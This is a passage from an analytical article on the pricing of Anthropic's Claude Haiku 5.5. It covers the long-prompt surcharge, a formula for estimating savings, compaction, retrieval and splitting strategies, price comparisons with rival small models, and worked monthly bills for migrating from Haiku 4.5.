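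Anthropic's customer examples don't help much with this either. Zheng (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes two. Rogo had Haiku 5.5 extract revenue figures from companies' annual filings while a larger model prepared the presentation, and Cognition used it as an assistant to Opus 5.5 in a coding product and reported lower costs. Zheng points out that the launch material omits the number of requests, the token distribution and the cost breakdown for these cases, so other businesses can't use them to calculate their own savings.

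### How to calculate the saving for one customer

A customer can replace Anthropic's average with its own figures. It needs three:

- L is the share of its Haiku 4.5 token spending that went to prompts that will be over 100,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5.
- r is the number of tokens its text takes on Haiku 5.5, divided by the number on Haiku 4.5.
- H is the cost of any added thinking at Haiku 5.5's prices, as a share of the old bill.

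The saving is then:

1 − r × (0.1 + 0.4 × L) − H

The expression in brackets is the average new price as a share of the old one. It is 0.1 if every prompt is short and 0.5 if every prompt is long. Multiplying by r adds the effect of the tokenizer. With Anthropic's figure of 1.3 for r, the formula becomes:

87% − 52% × L − H

To find L, the customer can multiply the length of each Haiku 4.5 prompt in its records, including any cached tokens, by r. L is the amount it paid for requests whose prompts come out above 100,000 tokens, divided by its total spending on tokens. If r is 1.3, these are the prompts that were longer than about 77,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5. Using the share of requests instead of the share of spending would overestimate the saving in the same way as the 81.8% above.

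The next table gives the result for several values of L, with r at 1.3 and no added thinking.

| Share of old spending on long prompts | Saving |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 23% | 75% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 75% | 48% |
| All | 35% |

If a customer spent 20% of its old bill on long prompts and the added thinking costs 4% of that bill, it saves 87% − 10.4% − 4% = 72.6%. H is the hardest of the three figures to predict, because old records can't show how much Haiku 5.5 will think. A trial run gives an estimate and also shows whether answers get longer or agents take more turns, which the formula leaves out.

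## What happens to the bill when prompts pass 100,000 tokens?

Once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, every token in the request costs five times as much. For a single document, that adds a few cents. The increase matters more for agents, which resend the conversation so far with each request, and a long session can cost nearly four times what it would at the lower rate. Customers can usually stay below the threshold by sending only relevant passages, splitting documents or summarizing earlier conversation. These methods save far more than they add in token costs, but they can make answers worse, so for some work it is better to pay the higher rate.

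### Who reaches the threshold

A prompt of more than about 77,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 exceeds 100,000 tokens on Haiku 5.5, so savings can differ greatly between prompts of similar length. A prompt of 76,000 tokens cost 7.6 cents on Haiku 4.5. On Haiku 5.5 it becomes 98,800 tokens and costs about 1 cent. A prompt of 78,000 tokens cost 7.8 cents on Haiku 4.5. On Haiku 5.5 it becomes 101,400 tokens and costs about 5.1 cents.

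Images can bring a prompt to the threshold sooner than text does. Haiku 5.5 processes large images in more detail than Haiku 4.5, and an image of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels takes about 2.5 times as many tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. The maximum for one image has risen from 1,568 tokens to 4,784, so 21 images of the largest size now exceed 100,000 tokens, compared with 64 on Haiku 4.5. A business that sends scanned pages can shrink them first, if the text stays legible.

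Long chats also grow faster with Haiku 5.5 because it keeps the thinking from all earlier turns in the prompt, where it counts as input. Haiku 4.5 kept only the latest turn's thinking. A chat with 50 replies and 400 tokens of thinking before each one carries about 20,000 tokens of old thinking. Customers can have the API clear it, but this invalidates the cache from the point where the thinking was cleared.

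Anthropic's token-counting service is free and allows 5,000 to 20,000 checks a minute, depending on the customer's usage tier, according to Anthropic's *Token counting*. It can't count tokens in requests that use Anthropic's web search, so for those the customer has to rely on the counts returned with each reply.

The API reports ordinary input, cache writes and cache reads separately, and the length of the prompt is the sum of all three. With caching on, software that tracks only ordinary input may record a few thousand tokens, or fewer, for a request billed at the higher rate.

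### An agent session of 40 requests

Suppose an agent on Haiku 5.5 makes 40 requests to finish a job. The first prompt has 20,000 tokens, and each later prompt is 4,000 tokens longer than the one before, because it adds the model's last reply and the result of its tool call. The lower rate applies through request 21, whose prompt has exactly 100,000 tokens. Requests 22 to 40 are billed at the higher rate because their prompts have 104,000 tokens or more.

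Without caching, the first 21 requests contain 1.26 million input tokens and cost about 13 cents. The last 19 contain 2.66 million and cost $1.33. The input for the whole session costs about $1.46, compared with 39 cents if the lower rate applied throughout. On Haiku 4.5 the same text would have cost about $3.02, so the customer still saves 52%. Output would add only about 3 cents for the session at 500 tokens per reply.

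Caching reduces the total to about 20 cents. Each request reads the previous prompt from the cache and writes only its 4,000 new tokens. But cached tokens count towards the threshold, so the last 19 requests are still billed at the higher rate and account for about 18 of the 20 cents. If every request were billed at the lower rate, the session would cost about 6 cents.

Compaction can also cut the cost, by replacing the conversation so far with a summary. Suppose the customer's software does this after request 21, and the next prompt is back to 20,000 tokens. Without caching, the input for the 40 requests then costs about 23 cents. Writing the summary takes an extra request that includes the whole conversation, which by then is 104,000 tokens long. That request is billed at the higher rate and costs about 6 cents, assuming a summary of 3,000 tokens.

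Compacting two requests earlier is cheaper. The summary request then has about 96,000 tokens and costs about 1 cent, and the remaining 21 requests end at exactly 100,000 tokens. The table includes the cost of the summary.

| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | $1.46 | $0.20 |
| Compaction after request 21 | $0.29 | $0.06 |
| Compaction after request 19 | $0.24 | $0.05 |

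### When to compact

By default, compaction may start too late to avoid Haiku 5.5's higher rate. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a documentation page written before the model came out, describes a server-side version that starts at 150,000 tokens by default. Customers can change this threshold to any figure of at least 50,000. With the default, the session above would send 12 requests at the higher rate, for about 76 cents without caching, before compaction began.

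A second version, which runs in the customer's own software, starts at 100,000 tokens by default, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. That is also slightly too late, because the summary request then exceeds 100,000 tokens. A setting of about 90,000 would leave room for one more step and the instruction to summarize.

Compacting much earlier than that reduces the cost by less than it reduces the number of tokens. In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) had an agent on Sonnet 5.5 process five support tickets, first without compaction and then with a summary whenever the prompt passed 5,000 tokens. Input fell from 109,269 tokens to 69,095, but output rose from 4,238 to 5,988 because the model had to write two summaries. The total number of tokens fell by 34%, but at Haiku 5.5's lower rate the cost would fall by only 24%, because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

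If both runs had used the cache fully, the one with compaction would have cost more, about 0.55 cents compared with 0.44. Cached input is so cheap that removing it saves less than the summaries cost. The two runs had different tickets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that customers who use caching should compact to avoid the higher rate, not just to shorten prompts.

A simpler option for agents that use many tools is to delete old tool results, such as files or web pages the model has already read. The API can do this automatically, without writing a summary. By default, it starts deleting when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The model can no longer see the deleted text, but it can usually run the tool again.

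Deleting text also makes the API rebuild the cache. If 60,000 tokens remain, storing all of them again costs 0.75 cents at the lower rate. Request 22 in the session above costs the same with its cache intact, because it is billed at the higher rate. Later requests cost about 0.1 cents each instead of almost 0.8, so rebuilding the cache pays for itself almost immediately.

Customers should use these built-in methods instead of editing the conversation with their own software. Haiku 5.5's earlier thinking stays valid only if everything before it in the prompt is unchanged, and the API may reject the request otherwise.

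### What summaries lose

After compaction, an agent has only the information in the summary. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted each task partway through, had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many steps as it had needed the first time. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarizing models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

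The effect of compaction timing depended on the type of task. In web research, where the agent's findings exist only in the conversation, the agent finished 52.9% of tasks when compaction came a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding, where the agent's work is saved in files, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. When it presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to stop too early.

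The test's limit on steps was strict, but a business could let its agent make extra requests to recover lost information. Even if the agent in the 40-request session had to do the whole job twice, input would cost about 49 cents with compaction, a third of the $1.46 it costs without compaction. An unnoticed wrong answer is a more serious risk than the cost of extra requests. Summaries can also be shorter than those in the test. In Anthropic's example, compaction shrinks a conversation from nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000.

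*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects on long technical jobs, such as rebuilding a program from scratch. Two models with million-token context windows scored almost the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. These jobs also leave most of the progress in files, so the result fits what Chen and colleagues found for coding. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse with early compaction on one of the three tests, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Salle and colleagues did not test compaction below 100,000 tokens, where Haiku 5.5 would need it.

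They also found that summaries leave out rules. In one set of tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and by the tenth summary about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A business's summary could leave out the rule that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval.

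In these tests, the rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request, stayed in place, so businesses can protect important rules by putting them there.

The choice of model to write the summary can also affect performance. Salle and colleagues report that summaries by a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, lowered the scores of some larger models on one test but not others. A customer could have Sonnet 5.5 summarize Haiku 5.5's work for better quality, but for the 96,000-token conversation above, that would cost about 22 cents, nearly as much as the rest of the session without caching.

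Shorter prompts can also improve accuracy. Models tend to make more mistakes as a prompt gets longer, even when it contains everything they need, and *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported drops in accuracy of between 13.9% and 85%. In one of the tests on small models in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), compaction raised the share of long coding sessions that a model solved from 41% to 53%, without changing the result on short ones. That model could take only 49,000 tokens at a time, far fewer than Haiku 5.5, so it had more to gain from compaction.

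### Sending only the relevant passages

For questions about documents, the cheapest method is usually retrieval, in which software searches the documents and sends the model only the passages that seem relevant. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) compares retrieval with sending the full documents. The full documents averaged 247,754 input tokens per question, and the retrieved passages about 8,500. Sending the full documents cost about 26 times as much on the two OpenAI models in the study.

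The gap would be wider on Haiku 5.5. If the token counts were the same, the full documents would cost 12.4 cents per question and the passages less than a tenth of a cent. The full documents would cost nearly 150 times as much because they have 29 times as many tokens and each token costs five times as much.

The quality of the answer then depends on the search, because the model receives only the passages the search finds. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that retrieval does better when a few passages hold the answer and the search finds them, while long prompts do better when the evidence is spread evenly across many documents. Retrieval suits a question about the notice period in a contract, but not a request to list every obligation in it.

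A customer can also trim documents without cutting them down to a few passages. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Anthropic cut the cost of a test of questions about office documents by about 72%, with no significant change in the score, by keeping only the most relevant sections of oversized documents and using batch processing. The batch discount halves the cost, so trimming must have cut the remaining half by about 44%. That test used Opus 5.5, which has no price threshold. On Haiku 5.5, trimming saves more if it brings a prompt below 100,000 tokens.

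### Splitting a document

When the whole document matters, the customer can send it in parts. The input for a 150,000-token document with 5,000 tokens of instructions costs 7.75 cents in one request, but 1.6 cents in two halves, each with its own copy of the instructions. A third request to combine the two answers adds about a tenth of a cent if each answer is 2,000 tokens long. In Aleinikov's example of summarizing a document of the same length, sending it whole costs about 4.7 times as much as sending it in two parts.

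Splitting a document saves money only because of the threshold. *ChunkRank* (2026) finds that at a constant price per token, splitting a document that fits in the context window doesn't save money, because the parts contain slightly more text in total than the whole.

The main risk of splitting is that the model misses connections between parts, such as a contract term defined on page 3 and used on page 90. On questions that required combining several facts, the splitting method in *ChunkRank* got 34.6% exactly right, compared with 55.1% when the model saw the whole text. On two other sets of questions, splitting did slightly better. The test used pieces of only 256 tokens to expose this weakness, so two halves of 75,000 tokens should lose far fewer connections.

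Customers can reduce the risk by overlapping the parts. With 5,000 tokens of instructions, each request can include 95,000 tokens of the document and still get the lower rate. Two parts of that size share 40,000 tokens and cost 2 cents in total. The overlap helps with connections between nearby pages, but not between the beginning and end of the document.

Splitting a long prompt can also improve the answers. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) reports that splitting has little downside when the parts are mostly independent, and that beyond a certain length, weaker models working on parts often beat a stronger model reading everything at once. When the parts depend heavily on each other, the result depends on how well the final step combines the partial answers.

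### Dividing a job among several agents

A large job can be split in the same way among separate agents that each return only a short result. If four agents each handled 10 of the 40 requests in the earlier session, starting from the same 20,000-token prompt, no prompt would exceed 56,000 tokens. The input would cost about 15 cents without caching, less than with compaction, because each conversation stays short.

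This works best when the parts are independent, such as forty invoices or a list of companies to look up. *SPD-RAG* (2026) warns that when models work on separate parts of a text, one part may depend on information in another, or two parts may contradict each other. The agent that combines the results needs enough detail to notice both problems. Separate agents can also lose some of the benefit of caching. Martin writes that they share a cache only if their prompts begin with exactly the same text and they use the same model and effort setting.

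### When the higher rate is worth paying

The higher rate is worth paying when the answer depends on the whole text and a mistake would cost more than a few cents, such as when checking a long contract for contradictions or running an investigation in which an early detail may matter later. Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that need precise recall of the beginning of a conversation.

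Splitting the 150,000-token document saves about 6 cents, while a minute of an employee's time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents. If splitting causes errors in more than about one document in five, and those errors take a minute per document to fix, sending the whole document is cheaper.

Whether splitting documents is worthwhile also depends on volume. At 6 cents each, splitting 100 documents a month saves $6, which won't pay for a developer to build and test the system. At 100,000 documents a month the saving is about $6,000, and it may be worth carefully measuring even a modest loss of accuracy. A customer can also use long prompts only for difficult questions. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) notes that long prompts generally give more accurate answers but cost much more, which has led developers to build systems that work this way. Another option is OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna,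 whose price goes up only above 272,000 tokens, according to KIberblick.

Customers who pay the higher rate can still use the usual batch and caching discounts. Sending the whole document in a batch costs about 3.9 cents. If a customer asks ten questions about the same document within a few minutes, caching reduces the total input cost from about 78 cents to 17, or 1.7 cents per question. Each question then costs about as much as sending the document once in two halves, and the model has the full text every time.

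## How does the price compare with earlier Haiku models and with rivals?

For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 is the cheapest Haiku yet. It costs the same per token as GPT-6 Luna, a small model that OpenAI released two weeks earlier, and it scores higher in Anthropic's own tests. The matching price suggests that Anthropic cut the price to compete. For longer prompts, Haiku 5.5 costs twice as much as Haiku 3 did in 2024 and up to five times as much as Luna. Long prompts cost more to serve, but that explains only part of the fivefold price increase above 100,000 tokens.

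### Earlier Haiku models

The price of Haiku rose fourfold in 2024 and stayed near that level for almost two years. The table shows prices per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output | Compared with Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3 | $0.25 | $1.25 | |
| Haiku 3.5, November 2024 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 4 times |
| Haiku 3.5, by October 2025 | $0.80 | $4.00 | 3.2 times |
| Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 4 times |
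| Haiku 5.5, lower rate | $0.10 | $0.50 | 60% less |
| Haiku 5.5, higher rate | $0.50 | $2.50 | 2 times |

Anthropic announced Haiku 3.5 on 22 October 2024, and customers expected it to cost the same as Haiku 3. On 4 November the company raised the price to $1 and $5 "to reflect its increase in intelligence", according to Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024). Anthropic argued that the small model had beaten Claude 3 Opus, its former flagship, on many benchmarks. The price later fell to $0.80 and $4, as Anthropic's price list of October 2025 shows, but the company priced Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5 again.

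By then Haiku was expensive for a small model. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, Willison (2025) had hoped for a rival to OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, which cost $0.05 for input and $0.40 for output, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which cost $0.075 and $0.30. Haiku 4.5 cost 20 times as much as GPT-5 Nano for input. Even Haiku 5.5's lower rate is above both rivals' 2025 prices.

The new tokenizer makes the price drop since Haiku 3 a little smaller than it appears in the table. A text of a million Haiku 3 tokens cost 25 cents to read on that model. If Haiku 3 split text the same way as Haiku 4.5, the same text costs about 13 cents on Haiku 5.5 at the lower rate, which is 48% less, and 65 cents at the higher rate.

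### GPT-6 Luna

The price of OpenAI's small model fell even faster. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026, it cost $1 for input, the same as Haiku 4.5, and $6 for output. On 30 July OpenAI cut those prices by about 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, followed on 22 September at $0.10 and $0.50, and Haiku 5.5 came out 15 days later at the same prices.

OpenAI lists cache reads on GPT-6 Luna at $0.01 per MTok and cache writes at $0.125, which also match Haiku 5.5's lower rate with the five-minute cache. Both companies charge one cent per web search and 10% more for regional processing.

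The prices differ on long prompts. Luna's price rises only when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens. A request with a 150,000-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of output costs $0.0775 on Haiku 5.5 and $0.0155 on Luna, a fifth as much. At 300,000 tokens, where the higher prices apply to both models, Haiku 5.5 costs 2.5 times as much as Luna.

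These figures assume equal token counts, but the two companies use different tokenizers. This is unlikely to change which model is cheaper for the 150,000-token prompt. Even with Luna's higher price above 272,000 tokens, its tokenizer would have to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens for Luna to cost as much as Haiku 5.5. Below 100,000 tokens the prices are equal, so the cheaper model is the one that uses fewer tokens, including thinking tokens. Customers can find out which one that is only by running the same requests on both.

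### Other small models

Meta's Muse Ember, released in November 2026, costs the same as Luna and Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Willison's *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* lists its price for longer prompts as $0.30 and $1.50, between those of the other two models. Its cache reads cost $0.004 per MTok, 60% less than theirs, which saves money for agents that resend a long conversation with every request.

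Google's small models cost more than Haiku 5.5 for short prompts. In late November, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 and $2.50. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in Google's latest family, costs 15 times as much as Haiku 5.5 at its lower rate. But Google doesn't charge extra for long prompts on any of the three, so both Flash-Lite models are cheaper than Haiku 5.5 for prompts above 100,000 tokens. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, cost $0.10 and $0.40 in June 2026, according to *Pricing table*, a third-party list.

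Some open-weight models are cheaper still. Their developers release them for download, so any company with suitable hardware can run them and set its own price. CostHawk's *Google pricing catalog*, updated on 16 November, lists Google's Gemma 4 26B at $0.068 for input and $0.225 for output, 32% and 55% below Haiku 5.5's lower rate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.14 and $0.28 in June. At those prices, it is cheaper than Haiku 5.5 for short prompts only if the output is more than about 18% as long as the input, and most classification and extraction tasks produce less than that. The strongest open-weight models are more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $2 and $10, the same as Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

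The next table gives the cost of two long requests, each with 1,000 tokens of output, and assumes equal token counts.

| Model | Input and output per MTok, short prompts | Price goes up above | 150,000-token prompt | 300,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 100,000 tokens | 7.75 cents | 15.25 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 272,000 tokens | 1.55 cents | 6.08 cents |
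| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | 200,000 tokens | 1.55 cents | 9.15 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (June price) | $0.14 / $0.28 | No increase listed | 2.13 cents | 4.23 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | No increase | 3.90 cents | 7.65 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 / $10.00 | No increase | 31 cents | 61 cents |

Anthropic's larger model, Sonnet 5.5, costs 20 times as much as Haiku 5.5 below the threshold but only 4 times as much above it. The gap is even smaller for cached text. Anthropic halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10 per MTok on the day it released Haiku 5.5, whose cache reads cost $0.05 at the higher rate. A long agent session that reads most of its prompt from the cache may therefore cost only two or three times as much on Sonnet 5.5.

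### Test scores and cost per task

Haiku 5.5 beat Luna on all six tests for which Anthropic published both models' scores, Riley reports. The table shows three of those tests, with Sonnet 5.5 for comparison. All the scores are Anthropic's own, as listed by Rijo.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 72.4% | 48.9% | 83.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (professional tasks done by typing commands) | 39.2% | 16.4% | 70.6% |
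| FrontierCode 1.1 (programming) | 46.4% | 42.4% | 52.1% |

At least one of these scores depends on a lot of thinking. The 39.2% on Terminal-Bench was at max effort. At medium, the default, Haiku 5.5 scored only about 20%, according to *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*, an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench itself and got 33% at max effort and 15% at medium. A customer who keeps the default setting should therefore expect much less of a lead over Luna on this kind of work.

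Haiku 5.5, Luna and Muse Ember cost the same per token for short prompts, but they can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Willison reproduces Artificial Analysis's November figures for its Intelligence Index:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | about 19 | 4 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, xhigh | about 23.5 | 10 cents |
| Muse Ember, xhigh | about 34 | 12 cents |
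| Haiku 5.5, xhigh | about 34.5 | 25 cents |

At low effort, Haiku 5.5 was the cheapest of the three models, and it scored twice as high as Luna did with thinking off (about 9.5, at 7 cents per task). At xhigh effort, it scored about the same as Muse Ember but cost twice as much. Some of the cost difference may come from prompts between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, which cost five times as much on Haiku 5.5 as on Muse Ember. The Index consists of difficult tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to sorting messages, which all three models may do well with hardly any thinking.

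### Why Anthropic cut the price

On its product page, Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as a model for "high-volume, cost-sensitive work" and lists the two rates, but doesn't explain the price cut or the threshold. In 2024 the company cited capability as the reason for its price. By that reasoning, Haiku 5.5 should have cost more than Haiku 4.5 because it is much more capable, so something other than capability must have pushed the price down.

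The most likely explanation is competition. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each set prices from their own costs, which are unlikely to be identical, the input, output and cache prices would probably not all have matched to the cent. Anthropic also had time to respond to Luna in the 15 days between the two releases, since it had changed Haiku 3.5's price within two weeks of announcing that model. 字母榜's *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, points out that Sonnet 5.5's new cache-read price also matches that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

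Pressure on prices had been growing for months. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that customers had become much more interested in price, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models were making it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to justify higher prices. 字母榜 infers from the timing that Anthropic also wanted to attract customers before its stock market listing, though Anthropic has not said so.

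Running the model may also have become cheaper. OpenAI linked its July price cuts to efficiency. In a passage Willison quotes, it says it used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the code that runs its models, which, together with other improvements to that code, cut the cost of serving them by 20%. That saving can't explain an 80% price cut, so OpenAI must have found other savings or accepted a lower profit on each token. The same is probably true of Anthropic, but it doesn't publish what each model costs to run.

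### Why long prompts cost more

Long prompts take more computation per token than short ones. Language models process text using a method called attention, which in its basic form compares each token with every token before it, so a prompt of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons. One prompt of 200,000 tokens needs about 20 billion comparisons, while 40 prompts of 5,000 tokens need about 0.5 billion in total. The customer pays for 200,000 tokens in both cases.

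Long prompts also take up more memory. While the model writes its reply, the server stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt, and the model reads them again for each new token it generates. A 200,000-token prompt takes as much of this memory as 40 prompts of 5,000 tokens, so the server can handle fewer requests at once. A long prompt therefore raises the cost of generating output as well as the cost of processing input. Many newer models use designs that reduce both costs but rarely remove them.

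These costs rise gradually, but Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 from the first token over the threshold. If part of the work per token is fixed and the rest grows in proportion to prompt length, doubling the length at most doubles the cost per token, so going from 100,000 tokens to 200,000 would justify at most twice the price. A fivefold difference is easier to justify between typical prompts on either side of the threshold, such as 10,000 and 150,000 tokens.

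Other surcharges for long prompts are smaller. OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output when a prompt exceeds Luna's limit. Google uses the same multiples for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic used them in 2025 for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 when prompts exceeded 200,000 tokens.

Anthropic now lists a single input price and a single output price for Sonnet 5.5 and for Opus 5.5, although both accept prompts of up to a million tokens and do the same kind of extra work on long prompts. A small model does less fixed work per token, so the work that grows with prompt length makes up a larger share of its total, which is a technical reason to price it differently. But Google's Flash-Lite models are also small and have no surcharge, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the threshold.

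Revenue may explain the rest. By the earlier estimate, work that cost customers $100 on Haiku 4.5 costs about $25 on Haiku 5.5, including $15 for long prompts. It would cost only $13 if the lower rate applied to every prompt. To earn the same $25 with a single price, Anthropic would have to charge about $0.19 per MTok for input, compared with Luna's $0.10. With the threshold, it can match Luna's price on about 90% of requests and still earn the $25.

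## What would a high-volume user save by switching from Haiku 4.5?

A business that pays $9,000 a month to classify short messages on Haiku 4.5 would pay about $1,200 to $2,200 on Haiku 5.5, depending on how many thinking tokens the model generates. A business that pays the same amount to read long contracts might save only about a third, unless it shortens its prompts. Switching takes some programming, because Haiku 5.5 rejects several settings that Haiku 4.5 accepts, but at this volume the saving can pay for the work within days. Anthropic has not announced when it will retire Haiku 4.5.

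### Three monthly bills

The bills below are hypothetical. Each comes to $9,000 on Haiku 4.5 at list prices, and the Haiku 5.5 figures assume the same text uses 30% more tokens.

| | Classifying messages | Reading contracts | Answering support questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 10 million | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Input tokens per request on Haiku 4.5 | 800 | 85,000 | 10,000 from the cache, 1,000 new |
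| Output tokens per request on Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Bill on Haiku 4.5 | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Bill on Haiku 5.5, no thinking | $1,170 (87% less) | $5,850 (35% less) | $1,170 (87% less) |
| Bill on Haiku 5.5, 200 thinking tokens per request | $2,170 (76% less) | $5,900 (34% less) | $1,470 (84% less) |

In the first bill, the messages and instructions cost $1,040 on Haiku 5.5 and the one-word answers cost $130. Thinking adds $1,000 at 200 tokens per message, which nearly doubles the Haiku 5.5 bill. The model would have to average about 1,570 thinking tokens per message for the switch to save nothing.

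The saving on the contracts is much smaller because the new tokenizer turns each 85,000-token prompt into 110,500 tokens, which is over the 100,000-token threshold. Cutting each prompt by about a tenth, for example by leaving out standard annexes, would bring it within the threshold and reduce the bill to about $1,065. Splitting each contract in two would save about as much, but with the risks to accuracy described earlier.

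The contract bill is also based on every contract having the same length. Suppose instead that half of them have 70,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 and half have 100,000. The average is still 85,000 and the old bill is still $9,000, but the shorter half qualifies for the lower rate. The new bill is $3,900, a saving of 57% instead of 35%. A business with long documents can't estimate its saving from their average length.

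Each customer support prompt opens with a long cached text, such as a company's return policies and instructions for tone. On Haiku 4.5, the cached text, the new text and the replies each cost $3,000 a month. Haiku 5.5 cuts each of these costs by 87%. Cache writes add almost nothing to the bill because, at about 70 questions a minute, each read renews the stored copy before it expires.

The $1,170 support bill on Haiku 5.5 depends on caching. If the software put something that changes with every request, such as the customer's name, at the start of the prompt, the API could not reuse the stored text and the bill would be $4,680.

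### Batch processing

Batch processing halves the cost of the classification job on either model:

| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5, no thinking | Haiku 5.5, 200 thinking tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answers | $9,000 | $1,170 | $2,170 |
| Batch | $4,500 | $585 | $1,085 |

A business that moves to Haiku 5.5 and starts using batches cuts its bill by 93.5%, from $9,000 to $585. Using batches with Haiku 4.5 would have saved $4,500.

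The batch discount, which requires waiting for results, saves $585 a month on Haiku 5.5, compared with $4,500 on Haiku 4.5. A business that uses batches only to afford the work could switch to Haiku 5.5, get its answers immediately and still pay 74% less than it does now.

### What customers have reported

These bills are calculated, and there are few published bills to check them against. The clearest first-hand costs are for single requests, such as the drawings Willison asked for.

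KIberblick concludes that customers with short, high-volume tasks save most of their bill as soon as they switch. It bases this on the price list, not on customers' actual bills.

### Changes to the software

A customer can't switch just by changing the model's name if its software uses certain older settings. According to the migration guide from Anthropic, these can make the API return an error instead of an answer:

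- Fixed thinking budgets, which the effort setting replaces.
- Sampling parameters (temperature, top_p and top_k), which control how much the model varies its wording. The customer removes them and uses instructions in the prompt instead.
- Prefilled answers. The customer can use the replacements described earlier, such as a tool that lists the permitted labels, or simply ask for a direct answer.
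- The older tool for operating a computer. Its replacement has a longer description, which takes about 4,500 input tokens per request instead of about 1,200. Even so, a million requests' worth of this overhead costs about $450 at Haiku 5.5's lower rate, compared with $1,200 on Haiku 4.5.

Some customers will have to remove the sampling parameters even if they stay on Haiku 4.5. The API version Anthropic released on 21 October 2026 rejects these parameters on every model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

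Errors like these are easy to find because the request fails the first time a developer tries it. Other changes let the request succeed but spoil the result. A reply from Haiku 5.5 can begin with a block of thinking, which by default contains no readable text, so software that takes the first block as the answer may record an empty label. Tight output limits can also cut off the reply. Customers can reduce this risk by raising the limits or choosing lower effort.

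Classification software can prevent thinking by forcing the model to use a tool, because Haiku 5.5 then starts its reply with the tool call. The API adds a 406-token instruction to each forced request. At ten million messages a month, that instruction costs $406, plus the cost of the tool's own description. Forcing the tool call is cheaper than letting the model think if it would otherwise average more than about 80 thinking tokens per message, but the model then can't reason about a difficult message before answering.

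The guide also mentions requests with "thinking turned off", which is further evidence that customers can turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5. They can check through Anthropic's Models API, which since October has reported whether each model accepts that setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The migration guide recommends lower effort for work that Haiku 4.5 did without thinking.

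Most of this work is routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a command that updates the code automatically and produces a checklist of what's left to do. KIberblick estimates that a customer who tests against the list of changes first can finish the switch in an afternoon. A business with many separate programs, or with strict rules for testing changes, will need longer.

If a developer costs $100 an hour, an afternoon spent on the switch costs about $400. The classification customer saves at least $6,830 a month, or about $228 a day, and recovers the $400 in two days. Two full weeks of work would cost $8,000 and take a little over a month to recover. A customer whose bill is only $90 a month saves about $78 a month, so recovering the cost of even one afternoon takes about five months.

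### Refusals and reserved capacity

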